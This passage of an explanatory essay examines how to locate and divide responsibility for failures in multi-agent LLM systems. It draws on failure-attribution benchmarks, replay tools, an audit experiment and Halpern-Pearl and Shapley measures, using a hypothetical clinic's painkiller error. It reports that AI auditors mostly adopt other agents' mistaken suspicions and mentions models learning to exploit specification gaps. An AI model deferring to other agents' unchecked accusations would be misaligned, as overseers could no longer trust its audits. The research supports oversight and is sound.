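Each method has a weakness that grows with the length of the log. Suppose a model reading step by step wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct steps. If 40 correct steps precede the real mistake, the model has a 13 percent chance of reaching it without a false objection (0.95⁴⁰). Narrowing a log of 100 steps to a single step by repeated halving takes seven decisions, and a model that makes each one correctly 80 percent of the time reaches the right step in 21 percent of cases. In the experiment, all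 three methods found almost none of the decisive steps in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

Combining methods helped a little. On the Magentic-One logs, Zhang and colleagues used the whole log to choose an agent and then searched only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy from 7.9 percent, for the ordinary step-by-step search, to 12.3 percent, but used 70 percent more tokens. The methods were more useful across many runs. All three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often, so a company could use them to decide which component to improve first. They did worst at finding the fault in a single run, which is what an injured patient's case would require.

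### Where accuracy stands in 2026

Newer models do much better on the same kind of log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short logs, at 52.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the long ones, at 39.3 percent. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Eleven correct answers out of 28 are compatible with a true rate from about 24 to 58 percent, so the ranking of the models means little, though the improvement over GPT-4o is probably real.

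Fuller records also make faults easier to find. Who&When stores what each agent produced but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this leaves at least 21 percent of its cases too ambiguous for a developer to resolve reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has complete traces of 220 failures from three systems. The best method without replay was a programming agent that could look up the input and output of any step. Using GPT-4o, it named the right agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Step accuracy fell to about 19 percent without the inputs and to about 17 percent with only the outputs.

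Chen and colleagues also let the agent test its suspicions by replay:

1. The agent proposes up to three suspect steps and predicts what each should have produced.
2. The system runs again up to the suspect step.
3. The software changes the request at that step to steer the component away from the suspected mistake.
4. The agent checks whether the next three steps match the prediction.

Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent and barely changed agent accuracy. The researchers stopped the replay after three steps because, in their experience, many failures come from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step often doesn't rescue a long run. A test this short can show that a correction improved the next few steps, but not that it would have prevented the failure.

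The largest gains come from models trained for the task. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) is a small model that represents a run as a graph of steps and a graph of agents, and learns from failures with known origins. It found the right agent in 81.0 percent of test cases and the right step in 63.3 percent. On the same cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model given a prompt, found the right step in 32.7 percent. A clinic with 20 unsafe answers a month would take a long time to collect enough labelled failures to train such a model on its own system. Jiang and colleagues report that their model also helped prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of run, but a supplier should demonstrate this on runs like the clinic's.

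Zheng and colleagues think that prompted models' internal calculations contain more information about the failure than their answers show. They trained linear probes, the same kind of tool as the first stage of Anthropic's classifiers, on the internal calculations of seven small open models. For Qwen 7B on the short logs, the probe chose the right step 47.6 percent of the time, while the best prompt reached 14.3 percent. They then amplified this internal signal while the model wrote its answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2 percent. However, the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not, so some of the gap may come from what the probe learned about this benchmark, such as where in a log mistakes tend to occur. The clinic couldn't use either technique on a model it reaches only through a supplier's API.

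None of these results shows what the best current models can do with complete traces, because Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o in their main tests, and Zheng and colleagues gave their newer models logs without inputs. For now, the clinic can use an automated search to suggest where to look, but the search will be wrong too often for the clinic to rely on it when deciding who is responsible for a patient's injury.

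### When the auditor reads reports instead of documents

The clinic may not get a complete trace. Its system involves three companies, and after a failure each might hand over only a report on what its own component did. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested what an auditor can learn from such reports.

The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying raw material, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, arrival at a distributor and arrival at a shop. One AI agent handled each step. In half the runs, Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. The other runs were identical but had no defect. Each agent saw the accumulated documents, but not the other agents' conclusions, and reported whether it had found a problem, what kind it was, which step it suspected, and its evidence.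 GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 played the agents in separate experiments. A third model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as auditor and named the step where the defect had entered, using either the reports or the original documents.

When GPT-4.1 Mini played the agents, the auditor found the fault's origin in 26.0 percent of cases from the reports and 63.9 percent from the documents. Most of the difference came from the 59.5 percent of cases in which no agent had named the true origin. In those cases, the auditor found it 4.1 percent of the time from the reports and 60.3 percent from the documents. Guessing among the five possible steps would have been right 20 percent of the time.

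The auditor did worse than guessing because it nearly always chose a step that some agent had already suspected. When every suspicion was wrong, it still chose a suspected step 94.4 percent of the time, so it could have been right in at most 5.6 percent of those cases.

Arslan then deleted only one field from the reports, the agent's suspected origin. In this table, "right" means at least one agent had named the true origin, and "wrong" means none had. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

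| Model playing the agents | Agents' suspicions | Auditor right, with the field (%) | Auditor right, without it (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1 | 45.2 | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5 | 55.7 | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7 | 35.4 | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6 | 71.6 | −9.0 |

The reports contained the same observations in both conditions, so a lack of evidence can't explain the 4.1 percent. But the field may not have been the only problem, since the auditor still did better with the documents (60.3 percent) than with the shortened reports (45.2 percent).

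The deletion also took away useful information when an agent had been right. Whether it helps overall depends on how often that happens:

$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong}) \cdot \Delta_{\text{wrong}} + P(\text{right}) \cdot \Delta_{\text{right}}$$

When Claude Haiku 4.5 played the agents, their suspicions were wrong in 27.2 percent of cases and right in 72.8 percent. The net effect of deletion is 0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0 = 7.3 − 6.6, or about +0.7 points, close to the overall change that Arslan reports, from 63.2 to 63.5 percent. With these two effects, deletion breaks even when the agents are wrong 25 percent of the time (9.0 ÷ 35.7), only slightly below the Claude agents' rate.

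The same calculation gives +18.6 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, but the reported overall accuracy rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0 to 35.5 percent. Arslan doesn't explain the discrepancy. The two overall figures may cover a different set of cases from the table. Until somebody resolves this, the separate effects are safer to cite than the total.

Deletion also helped when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the auditors, raising accuracy in the "wrong" cases by between 8.5 and 39.0 points. In a second simulation, of six companies building and releasing software, accuracy in these cases rose by 47.7 and 61.1 points, and deletion did no measurable harm when the agents were right. Arslan suggests that the software documents contained enough other evidence to locate the fault. A clinic could not assume either the benefit or the harm without measuring both on its own cases.

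Arslan also tested whether the auditor would blame an agent when there was no defect. In runs where some agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an agent in 34.4 percent of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini's reports and 62.6 percent with Claude's. In the 7,996 defect-free runs where no agent had raised an alarm, it never blamed one. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor passes on accusations more than it checks them. The false alarms support that reading, but the runs without alarms are weaker support because blaming no agent was the right answer. A real fault that no component detects, as with the painkiller, is more worrying for the clinic, and the results for runs with defects don't report such faults separately.

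### How much weight Arslan's result can bear

Arslan originally set out to test a different, preregistered hypothesis, that agents sharing responsibility flag problems less often than agents with individual responsibility and that this gap widens as the chain gets longer. The chain always had six steps, but the number of companies running them was one, three or six. The data did not support the hypothesis. The estimated change in the gap was +1.1 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and both intervals included zero.

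The original plan included comparing reports with documents but not deleting the field, and Arslan calls the deletion exploratory. Analyses added after seeing the data deserve more suspicion, because a researcher who tries many will find some striking results by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation here, because the effect is large and reappeared in two later tests whose protocols Arslan fixed before collecting the data.

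The design has other limits. The companies, documents and defects were all artificial. Only one person checked a sample of the cases, and judged it arguable whether the missing document mattered in half of the sampled missing-document cases. The agents were also small models. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step in 95 percent of its reports on missing documents, so an auditor that inherited its suspicions had unusually poor ones to work from. But the effect was even larger for contradictory quantities, so this tendency doesn't explain it.

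Arslan recommends keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a system can withhold the conclusions from the auditor. The clinic could reasonably extend this by having the auditor record one answer before reading the conclusions and another afterward. A person could then examine the cases in which the answer changes. None of the studies described here tested this variant, and it would require a second audit of each case.

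### Tracing the painkiller error

Suppose the clinic has a full trace, and the pharmacist has learned of the patient's injury. The investigation could proceed as follows:

1. **State what should have happened.** The pharmacist reads the full record and writes down the correct outcome: the patient has kidney disease, so the assistant should not have recommended the drug. Chen and colleagues found that search methods did better when they had the correct answer.
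2. **Confirm what ran.** The investigator checks the served-model records and the version of each component's instructions.
3. **Follow the missing fact forward.** The record store returned the kidney line, and the summariser received it. The summary does not contain it, and neither does anything after that. This comparison needs no language model.
4. **List the other suspects.** The specialist never asked about kidney disease, and the validator approved the answer. The investigator should do this before reading any company's account of the failure, for the reason that Arslan's auditor illustrates.
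5. **Run the case again without changes.** Models vary from run to run, so the investigator needs to know how often the original inputs lead to the same failure.
6. **Correct one step and run it again.** The investigator adds the kidney line to the summary, leaves everything else alone, and repeats the run as many times as before. Then the original summary goes back in, and the next suspect gets its own correction.

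The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Single change | Unsafe advice reached the patient, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Kidney line added to the summary | 1 |
| Specialist told to ask about kidney disease first | 4 |
| Validator given the diagnosis list | 3 |
| Newer model as specialist, same summary | 18 |

Three of the changes prevent most of the failures. The summary is the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' rule because it came first. The last row suggests that upgrading the specialist alone would waste the clinic's money. If the unchanged run had failed in only 3 of 20 cases, the investigator would need many more runs to tell a correction from chance.

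The correction must not contain the answer. Adding the line "kidney disease", exactly as it appears in the record, tests whether the omission mattered. Adding "do not recommend this painkiller" would prevent the failure but show only that the specialist follows instructions. The replay should also use tool results from the trace instead of calling the real tools, because the patient's record may have changed since the original run and a live run could book an appointment or send a second message.

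If a supplier has retired the model that wrote the original summary, the investigator can still test the later steps using the stored summary. But if the specialist's model has also been retired, the replay tests a system that the patient never used. The clinic could reduce this risk by asking its suppliers for notice before they retire a model, and by replaying serious cases promptly.

Another replay can show whether the summariser left the line out because of its instruction, which might, for example, have limited it to the five most recent entries. The investigator changes the instruction to require every diagnosis and runs the summariser 20 times. If the line now appears every time, the fault entered when somebody wrote the original instruction. An investigator who searched only the steps of this run would still blame the summariser, because the instruction was written before the run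 began.

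## Dividing causal responsibility among the models

Under the decisive-error rule, the summariser is responsible because its mistake came first. But in the invented replays, each of three separate corrections prevented most of the harm. An engineer told only that the summariser was at fault might leave the specialist unchanged, and the summariser's supplier could fairly object to being held responsible for the whole failure. Dividing responsibility requires a test for whether something is a cause and a rule for how much weight to give each cause.

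### The but-for test and where it fails

An act is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Replaying a run with a single correction to one model's output applies the same test to that model.

The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own. In Halpern's example, an arsonist drops a match in a forest and lightning strikes the same forest. Either would have started the fire without the other, so neither counts as a cause under the test. The test also fails when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so Suzy's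 throw isn't a but-for cause, even though it broke the bottle.

### Actual causation

Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with both problems by running the but-for test under altered circumstances. It starts from a model of the situation, made of variables and equations that give each variable's dependence on the others. An event X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome O if three conditions hold:

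1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. There is some setting w of other variables W under which a different value of X would have prevented the outcome. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under that setting, even if variables on the path from X to O go back to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The but-for part of condition 2 is written

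$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg O$$

The lightning counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if nobody had dropped a match. The rest of condition 2 rules out Billy's throw as a cause, because his rock never hit the bottle and, with that fact held fixed, his throw alone would not have broken it.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later simplified condition 2, so that other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the match and the lightning together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. Each is "part of a cause", which Halpern thinks is often what people mean by a cause. Every but-for cause is a cause under all versions of the definition.

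### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a number between 0 and 1. If an event is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0. Otherwise it is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1. The six degrees add up to 6, so they can't be read as percentages of the victory.

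### The Shapley value

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, and it can divide a failure in the same way. For any group S of components, let v(S) be 1 if harm occurs when the components in S behave as they did in the failed run and all the others act properly, and 0 if it does not. With n components, the share of component i is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

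where N is the set of all components. There is an easier way to read this. Start from a run in which everything works, bring in the faults one at a time in random order, and note which fault turns the safe run into a harmful one. A component's share is the chance that it is the one.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend using the Shapley value to divide blame with three requirements. The agents' shares must add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and if an agent adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. Young had already proved that no other rule meets all three.

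### The clinic's case in three versions

Suppose the clinic had told the summariser to include every diagnosis, told the specialist to ask about any disease that makes a drug unsafe, and given the validator the full record to check the advice against. All three failed. Correcting any one of them would have protected the patient, so each is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The harm appears only when the last of the three faults is added, and each component is last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3.

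In the original case, the validator saw only the summary. If its task was to compare the answer with the summary, it did that correctly, and its degree and share are both 0 because acting properly would have changed nothing. The summariser and the specialist each keep a degree of 1 and have a share of 1/2. The specialist also had only the summary, but it could have asked the patient, as its instructions required.

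In another version of the case, correcting one fault would not have been enough. The specialist only looks up the usual dose, and does so correctly. The validator should block any drug that is unsafe with a disease listed in the summary. The summary omits the kidney disease, and the validator also has a fault that would have made it approve this painkiller for a kidney patient. Preventing the harm required both the summary and the validator to be correct, so neither fault is a but-for cause. Each would become one if the other were corrected, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the faults are added one at a time, the first is enough to cause the harm. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so the Shapley shares are also 1/2.

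| Version (values for summariser, specialist, validator) | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three could have prevented the harm | All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| The validator saw only the summary | Summariser and specialist | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| The summariser and the validator both had to work | Neither | 1/2, not at issue, 1/2 | 1/2, not at issue, 1/2 |

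### Why the measures disagree

When any one of three components could have prevented the harm, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the degrees add up to 3, while the Shapley shares add up to 1. The degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on one component, and it isn't lowered when the outcome also depends on others. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They point out that a voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second might fairly say that he wasn't the only one responsible. The Shapley value gives the first voter a share of 1 and the second a share of 1/100.

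For repairs, the degree is more useful than the Shapley share. The summariser's Shapley share is 1/2 both when the validator saw only the summary and when safety needed both. Fixing the summariser alone would have prevented the harm in the first case but achieved nothing in the second, and only the degree differs between the two. The degrees can't help the clinic split the cost of an investigation, because three suppliers can't each pay all of it.

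The degree of responsibility can also describe a system that works. If all three safeguards act properly and any one is enough, each has degree 1/3 for the patient's safety, because the other two would have to fail before it became critical. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. By this measure, a well-protected system has no component with a high degree.

Neither measure reflects how serious each fault was. Chockler and Halpern describe two people who overload a porch, one with 900 pounds of garbage and the other with 100. The porch would have held under either load alone, so the Shapley value gives each person half, which seems wrong to many people. The clinic's equal thirds have the same weakness. Each fault gets a third because all three were necessary, and the shares would be the same if the summariser dropped diagnoses every day and the specialist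 had forgotten to ask only once.

The answer also depends on how much detail the investigator includes in the causal model of the run. Suppose that, in the version where safety needed both, the validator had crashed and approved the answer by default without reading the summary. If the causal model contains only the two faults, responsibility still splits evenly. If it also includes how the approval came about, the crash resembles Suzy's rock and the omission resembles Billy's. Only the crash is then a cause, because the validator never compared the answer with the summary and so the omission had no effect. The Shapley shares stay at 1/2 each, because they depend only on which combinations of faults lead to harm.

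In such cases, Halpern generally advises finding a variable that differs between the two explanations, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body. For the clinic, that would be a line in the trace showing whether the comparison ran. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes, on related grounds, methods that value each agent by altering the system and rerunning it. These methods measure what other runs would have produced rather than what each agent contributed to the actual run, where agents passed on and reused particular messages.

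### What "acting properly" presupposes

Every calculation above compares what a component did with what a specification required it to do. The components could write the same words in all four rows of this table.

| What the instructions required | Summariser | Specialist | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include every diagnosis; ask about diseases that make the drug unsafe; check the advice against the record | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
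| The same, but the validator compares the advice only with the summary | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| In addition, the specialist may rely on the summary without asking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In addition, the summariser includes only the five most recent entries, and the kidney line is the sixth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row there is nothing to divide, because every component met its specification and the fault lies in the instructions.

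Halpern's account of causation also depends on norms. In his example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have given the medicine, so without further assumptions all 100 omissions are causes of his illness. Halpern therefore ranks situations by how normal they are. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not the others, which singles out the one who forgot. A validator that approved a fault nobody had asked it to look for is in the same position as the other 99 doctors. Halpern draws such norms from statutes, contracts and the conduct of a reasonable person. A seat belt that broke in a fatal crash could be a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but if it met the standard, the blame would go to the force of the crash.

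This solves the problem of the doctors, but Halpern admits that a modeller who may choose the norms can make almost any cause disappear. In the clinic's case the modeller might be a supplier, and a supplier that writes a narrow enough specification for its own model will never be assigned any share of responsibility. The clinic should therefore settle the specifications before the system goes live and check that together they cover the whole task. This check will show, before anyone takes a tablet, whether the last row of the table describes its contracts.

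When a model's share is zero, investigators should also ask whether someone withheld information it needed. The validator that saw only the summary gets 0 because someone chose a setting that withheld the record. The calculation can include that setting as a separate component. The clinic's data-flow map provides the standard for judging it, since the map lists the patient's diagnoses among the things the validator needs. If the validator would have blocked the advice had it seen the diagnoses, as it mostly did in the invented replays, the harm required three faults: the summariser's omission, the specialist's failure to ask, and the setting. Each has a share of 1/3. The validator still has 0, but the summariser and the specialist each fall from 1/2 to 1/3, and the remaining 1/3 belongs to whoever chose the setting. A calculation that includes only the models will assign that person's share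 to the models' suppliers.

### When the specialist had a reason to doubt

Suppose the summary omits the kidney disease but lists a medicine that doctors prescribe mainly to kidney patients. The specialist's degree of responsibility is 1 with or without this clue, although the failure to ask seems worse with the clue.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish degree of responsibility from degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that seemed possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

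Suppose that at the clinic, 2 percent of patients whose summary shows no sign of kidney disease have it, compared with 40 percent of those whose summary lists a medicine that suggests it. The specialist's degree of blame for recommending the dose without asking is then 0.02 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and note that a court might judge him by what he believed or by what he should have known. It isn't clear what judging a language model by what it believed would mean. The frequencies are a better basis for assigning blame because the clinic can count them.

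Prevention also has a cost. Friedenberg and Halpern build on an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in which the blameworthiness of an action compared with an alternative is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Here δ is how much the alternative would have lowered the chance of harm, and c is its extra cost. N sets how much weight costs get and must be larger than every cost. If N is 100 and asking the patient a question has a cost of 5, the specialist with the clue scores 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38.

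The cost term also explains why the validator that saw only the summary deserves its zero, or close to it. According to Naumov and Tao's *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), an agent is blamable only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. Read literally, this condition doesn't excuse the validator, because it could always have blocked the answer, and a block would have protected the patient whatever the record contained. But without a sign of kidney disease, the validator could have been sure of protecting this patient only by blocking the same advice for everyone. If that costs 80, its score is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004.

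Scoring individuals separately can still miss a failure that belongs to a group. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if ten or more overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects the others to overfish, so his own restraint would change nothing and his blameworthiness is close to 0, although together they killed off the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern propose scoring the group first, taking into account how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then dividing that score among them with the Shapley value. The group's score is low if the fishermen share no language and high if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing.

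In the version where safety needed both the summariser and the validator to work correctly, the suppliers are like the fishermen. Each can truthfully object that correcting its own model alone would not have helped. But the company that assembled the system could have cheaply run a joint test with a fictitious kidney patient, which would have exposed the problem.

### When the router chose a weaker model

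A weaker model makes a particular error more likely, but not certain. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. If the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that he would have avoided it without the spraying is 1/3, and this is the farmer's degree of blame.

The same reasoning applies to the router. If the weaker model gave harmful advice on 30 percent of incomplete summaries and the stronger one on 20 percent, the degree of blame for choosing the weaker model would be 1/3. This assumes that the stronger model is never wrong where the weaker one is right, which is probably too generous. In the invented replays, a newer specialist reduced unsafe runs from 19 to 18 out of 20. The degree of blame would then be about 1/19, but a difference of one run could easily be chance.

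The router also has a specification. If its rule was to pick the cheapest model above a quality threshold, and it did, then its share of the responsibility is 0, and the next question is whether whoever set the threshold is responsible. If the router broke its rule but every available model would have given the same advice, the fault is worth fixing but did not cause this patient's harm.

### Shares over many runs

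A contract between the clinic and its suppliers would more likely depend on results over a year than on one patient. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study that case. They start from the gap between the best average result that a team of agents could achieve and the result it does achieve, and compare rules for dividing the gap. (A later paper, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), returns to specific events in a single run.)

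Their most awkward finding for a contract is that an agent's Shapley share can go up when the agent improves. The table below uses made-up numbers for the clinic to show how this can happen. It gives the percentage of safe answers for two kinds of summary, with the clinic's current specialist and with an ideal one.

| | Present specialist | Ideal specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 80 | 100 |
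| Short summary | 85 | 88 |

The present specialist performs poorly on long texts, so short summaries suit it better. With full summaries, the result is 20 points below the best possible score of 100. If the summariser changes first, switching to short summaries can gain 5 points. If the specialist changes first, the result rises to 100, and changing the summariser then adds nothing. The summariser's share of the gap is the average of 5 and 0, or 2.5 points, and the specialist's share is the other 17.5.

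Suppose the summariser's supplier now switches to short summaries, and safety rises from 80 to 85 percent, leaving a gap of 15 points. Making the summariser ideal first would not improve safety. If the specialist is made ideal first, safety rises only to 88 percent because the summaries are still short, and the remaining 12 points are attributed to the summariser. Averaging 0 and 12 gives the summariser a share of 6 points. If penalties were proportional to this share, the supplier would pay more than twice as much as before, even though its change made patients safer.

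Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider simpler rules, such as blaming each agent for the improvement it could have achieved alone. This rule never penalises an agent for improving, but it can assign more blame than the whole gap. With full summaries, it would assign 5 points to the summariser and 20 to the specialist, a total of 25, although the gap is only 20. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes exactly the whole gap, treats equal contributors equally and depends only on what each agent contributes, so no rule can have those three properties and also always reward improvement. Their own rule gives up the first property and leaves some of the blame unassigned. A clinic might well accept that in return for suppliers having no reason to avoid improving.

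They also propose that an agent should never receive more blame merely because the records of its behaviour are incomplete. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, the rules that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to such gaps. The principle is fair to a supplier whose logs someone else lost, but without exceptions it would also reward a supplier for keeping no logs. The contract should therefore treat missing logs as a breach in itself.

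Formulas for dividing responsibility also influence the behaviour they measure. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates stable strategies for agents that trade off their Shapley share of responsibility against reward. A supplier's managers could make the same trade-off.

### Measuring the shares on language-model agents

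Language models behave differently from run to run, so v(S) becomes a frequency instead of 0 or 1. In the replays, correcting only the summary prevented 18 of the 19 failures, correcting only the specialist's instructions prevented 15, and correcting only the validator's input prevented 16. These add up to 49, far more than the 19 failures. If any two corrections together prevent all 19, the Shapley shares are 38, 30 and 32 percent. The 32 percent belongs to the setting that withheld the diagnoses, because the replay changed what the validator saw and not the model itself. Twenty runs per row are far too few to rank the three shares.

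The calculation requires running the system with every combination of corrections. With three corrections there are eight combinations, which takes 160 runs if each combination is run 20 times. Ten corrections would make 1,024 combinations and take over 20,000 runs, so practical methods use a random sample of the orders in which the corrections could be applied.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that measures how each step of an agent's run affects the outcome. It returns to a step, lets the same model decide again, runs everything after it many times, and compares the outcomes with the original. Rerunning an early step also reruns all the later ones, so a harmless first step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. Zhang and colleagues select the earliest decisive mistake, so the two methods can pick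 different components from the same trace.

Shah tested the tool on artificial systems with known causes. In one, harm occurred only if two steps both went wrong, as happens when any one component could have prevented the harm. Testing each step separately counted the same harm twice. The tool's Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third, close to the correct total of 0.91. This shows that the calculation works where the answer is known, but it is only weak evidence of how the tool would perform on real failures, which involve more steps and tools with lasting effects. Shah leaves such tools out of scope.

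Another limitation is that a redraw measures whether the same model would usually have done better, while the clinic wants to know what would have happened if the model had acted properly. A summariser that drops the kidney line every time will drop it again, so the tool's result would be that the step made no difference. For faults that repeat like this, the investigator needs the tool's other operations, which force a particular action or edit what the model reads.

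Rerunning an agent is slow, so some methods look for causes in existing logs. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) combines Shapley values with causal inference, arguing that language models asked to judge a log often mistake symptoms for causes. According to Shah, the method works from static logs, so its results depend on how well it infers what would have happened in an altered run. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley-style credit to train the agents. The clinic's suppliers should be careful with this kind of training, because a specification with a gap would teach the models not to fill it.

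### Whether a model can be blamed

Some people will object that none of this is blame. A model has no intentions to hold against it and can't make amends, and talk of a summariser's guilt may distract from the people who bought and configured it. Chockler and Halpern partly agree, since they consider intentions necessary for moral judgement and deliberately leave them out of their definitions.

The objection to the word is correct, and a letter to the patient shouldn't use that word. The numbers are still useful. An engineer can tell from a degree of 1 that one repair would have prevented the harm, and two companies can use Shapley shares as a starting point for dividing the cost of a failure. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to injury cases in which the damage from each act depended on earlier acts, and found that the results fitted some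 existing case law.

The philosopher David Cooper has a deeper objection, which applies to people as much as to models. He compares some group failures to a stew whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient has its own portion of the taste. Assigning a third of the responsibility to each of the clinic's safeguards, when all three had to fail, is much like dividing up that taste. The figure of a third comes from the decision that the shares must add up to one, and no experiment could have shown it to be a quarter instead. A contract may adopt the equal split as a convention, but the clinic shouldn't present it as a measurement.

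## Assigning responsibility to people and companies

A model with a third of the causal responsibility can't compensate the patient or explain itself to a court, so people and companies have to. In the clinic's case, these are the clinic, the company that assembled the system (lawyers often call it the integrator) and the two model suppliers, and each can blame the others.

### How responsibility gets lost

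In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to say who is morally responsible for it. At the clinic, one engineer wrote the summariser's instructions, another chose what the validator sees, and a manager approved the purchase. Each may truthfully say their own part looked reasonable.

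Thompson's answer was to keep judging individuals by what each contributed and could have known. An engineer is still responsible for a mistake even if nine colleagues also made mistakes. This approach works less well when every contribution was reasonable and the harm came from how the contributions fitted together. In later work, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for the design of the organisation. At the clinic, that would mean giving someone the job of checking whether the parts cover the whole task.

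The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could predict and control what it does. When a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker and operator may be unable to do either, so blaming them seems unjust.

But somebody decided to use an unpredictable machine, and that person can answer for the decision. Nobody could have predicted that the summariser would drop this line, but anyone who works with language models knows that summaries leave things out, and someone still made the summary the only source for advice on doses. Matthias's argument is also about blame, and courts can order compensation without assigning blame.

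In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, whose errors got most of the attention although automation had shaped what they could see and do. The clinic's nurse would be in the same position with nine hours of flagged answers to read in a shift.

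Some operators could have prevented the accident, however, and excusing all of them would remove a reason to be careful. I think the fair test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to act. A nurse who sees only the summary lacks the information, through no fault of her own.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A patient would naturally complain to the clinic first. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered whether a company can deny responsibility for what its chatbot tells a customer.

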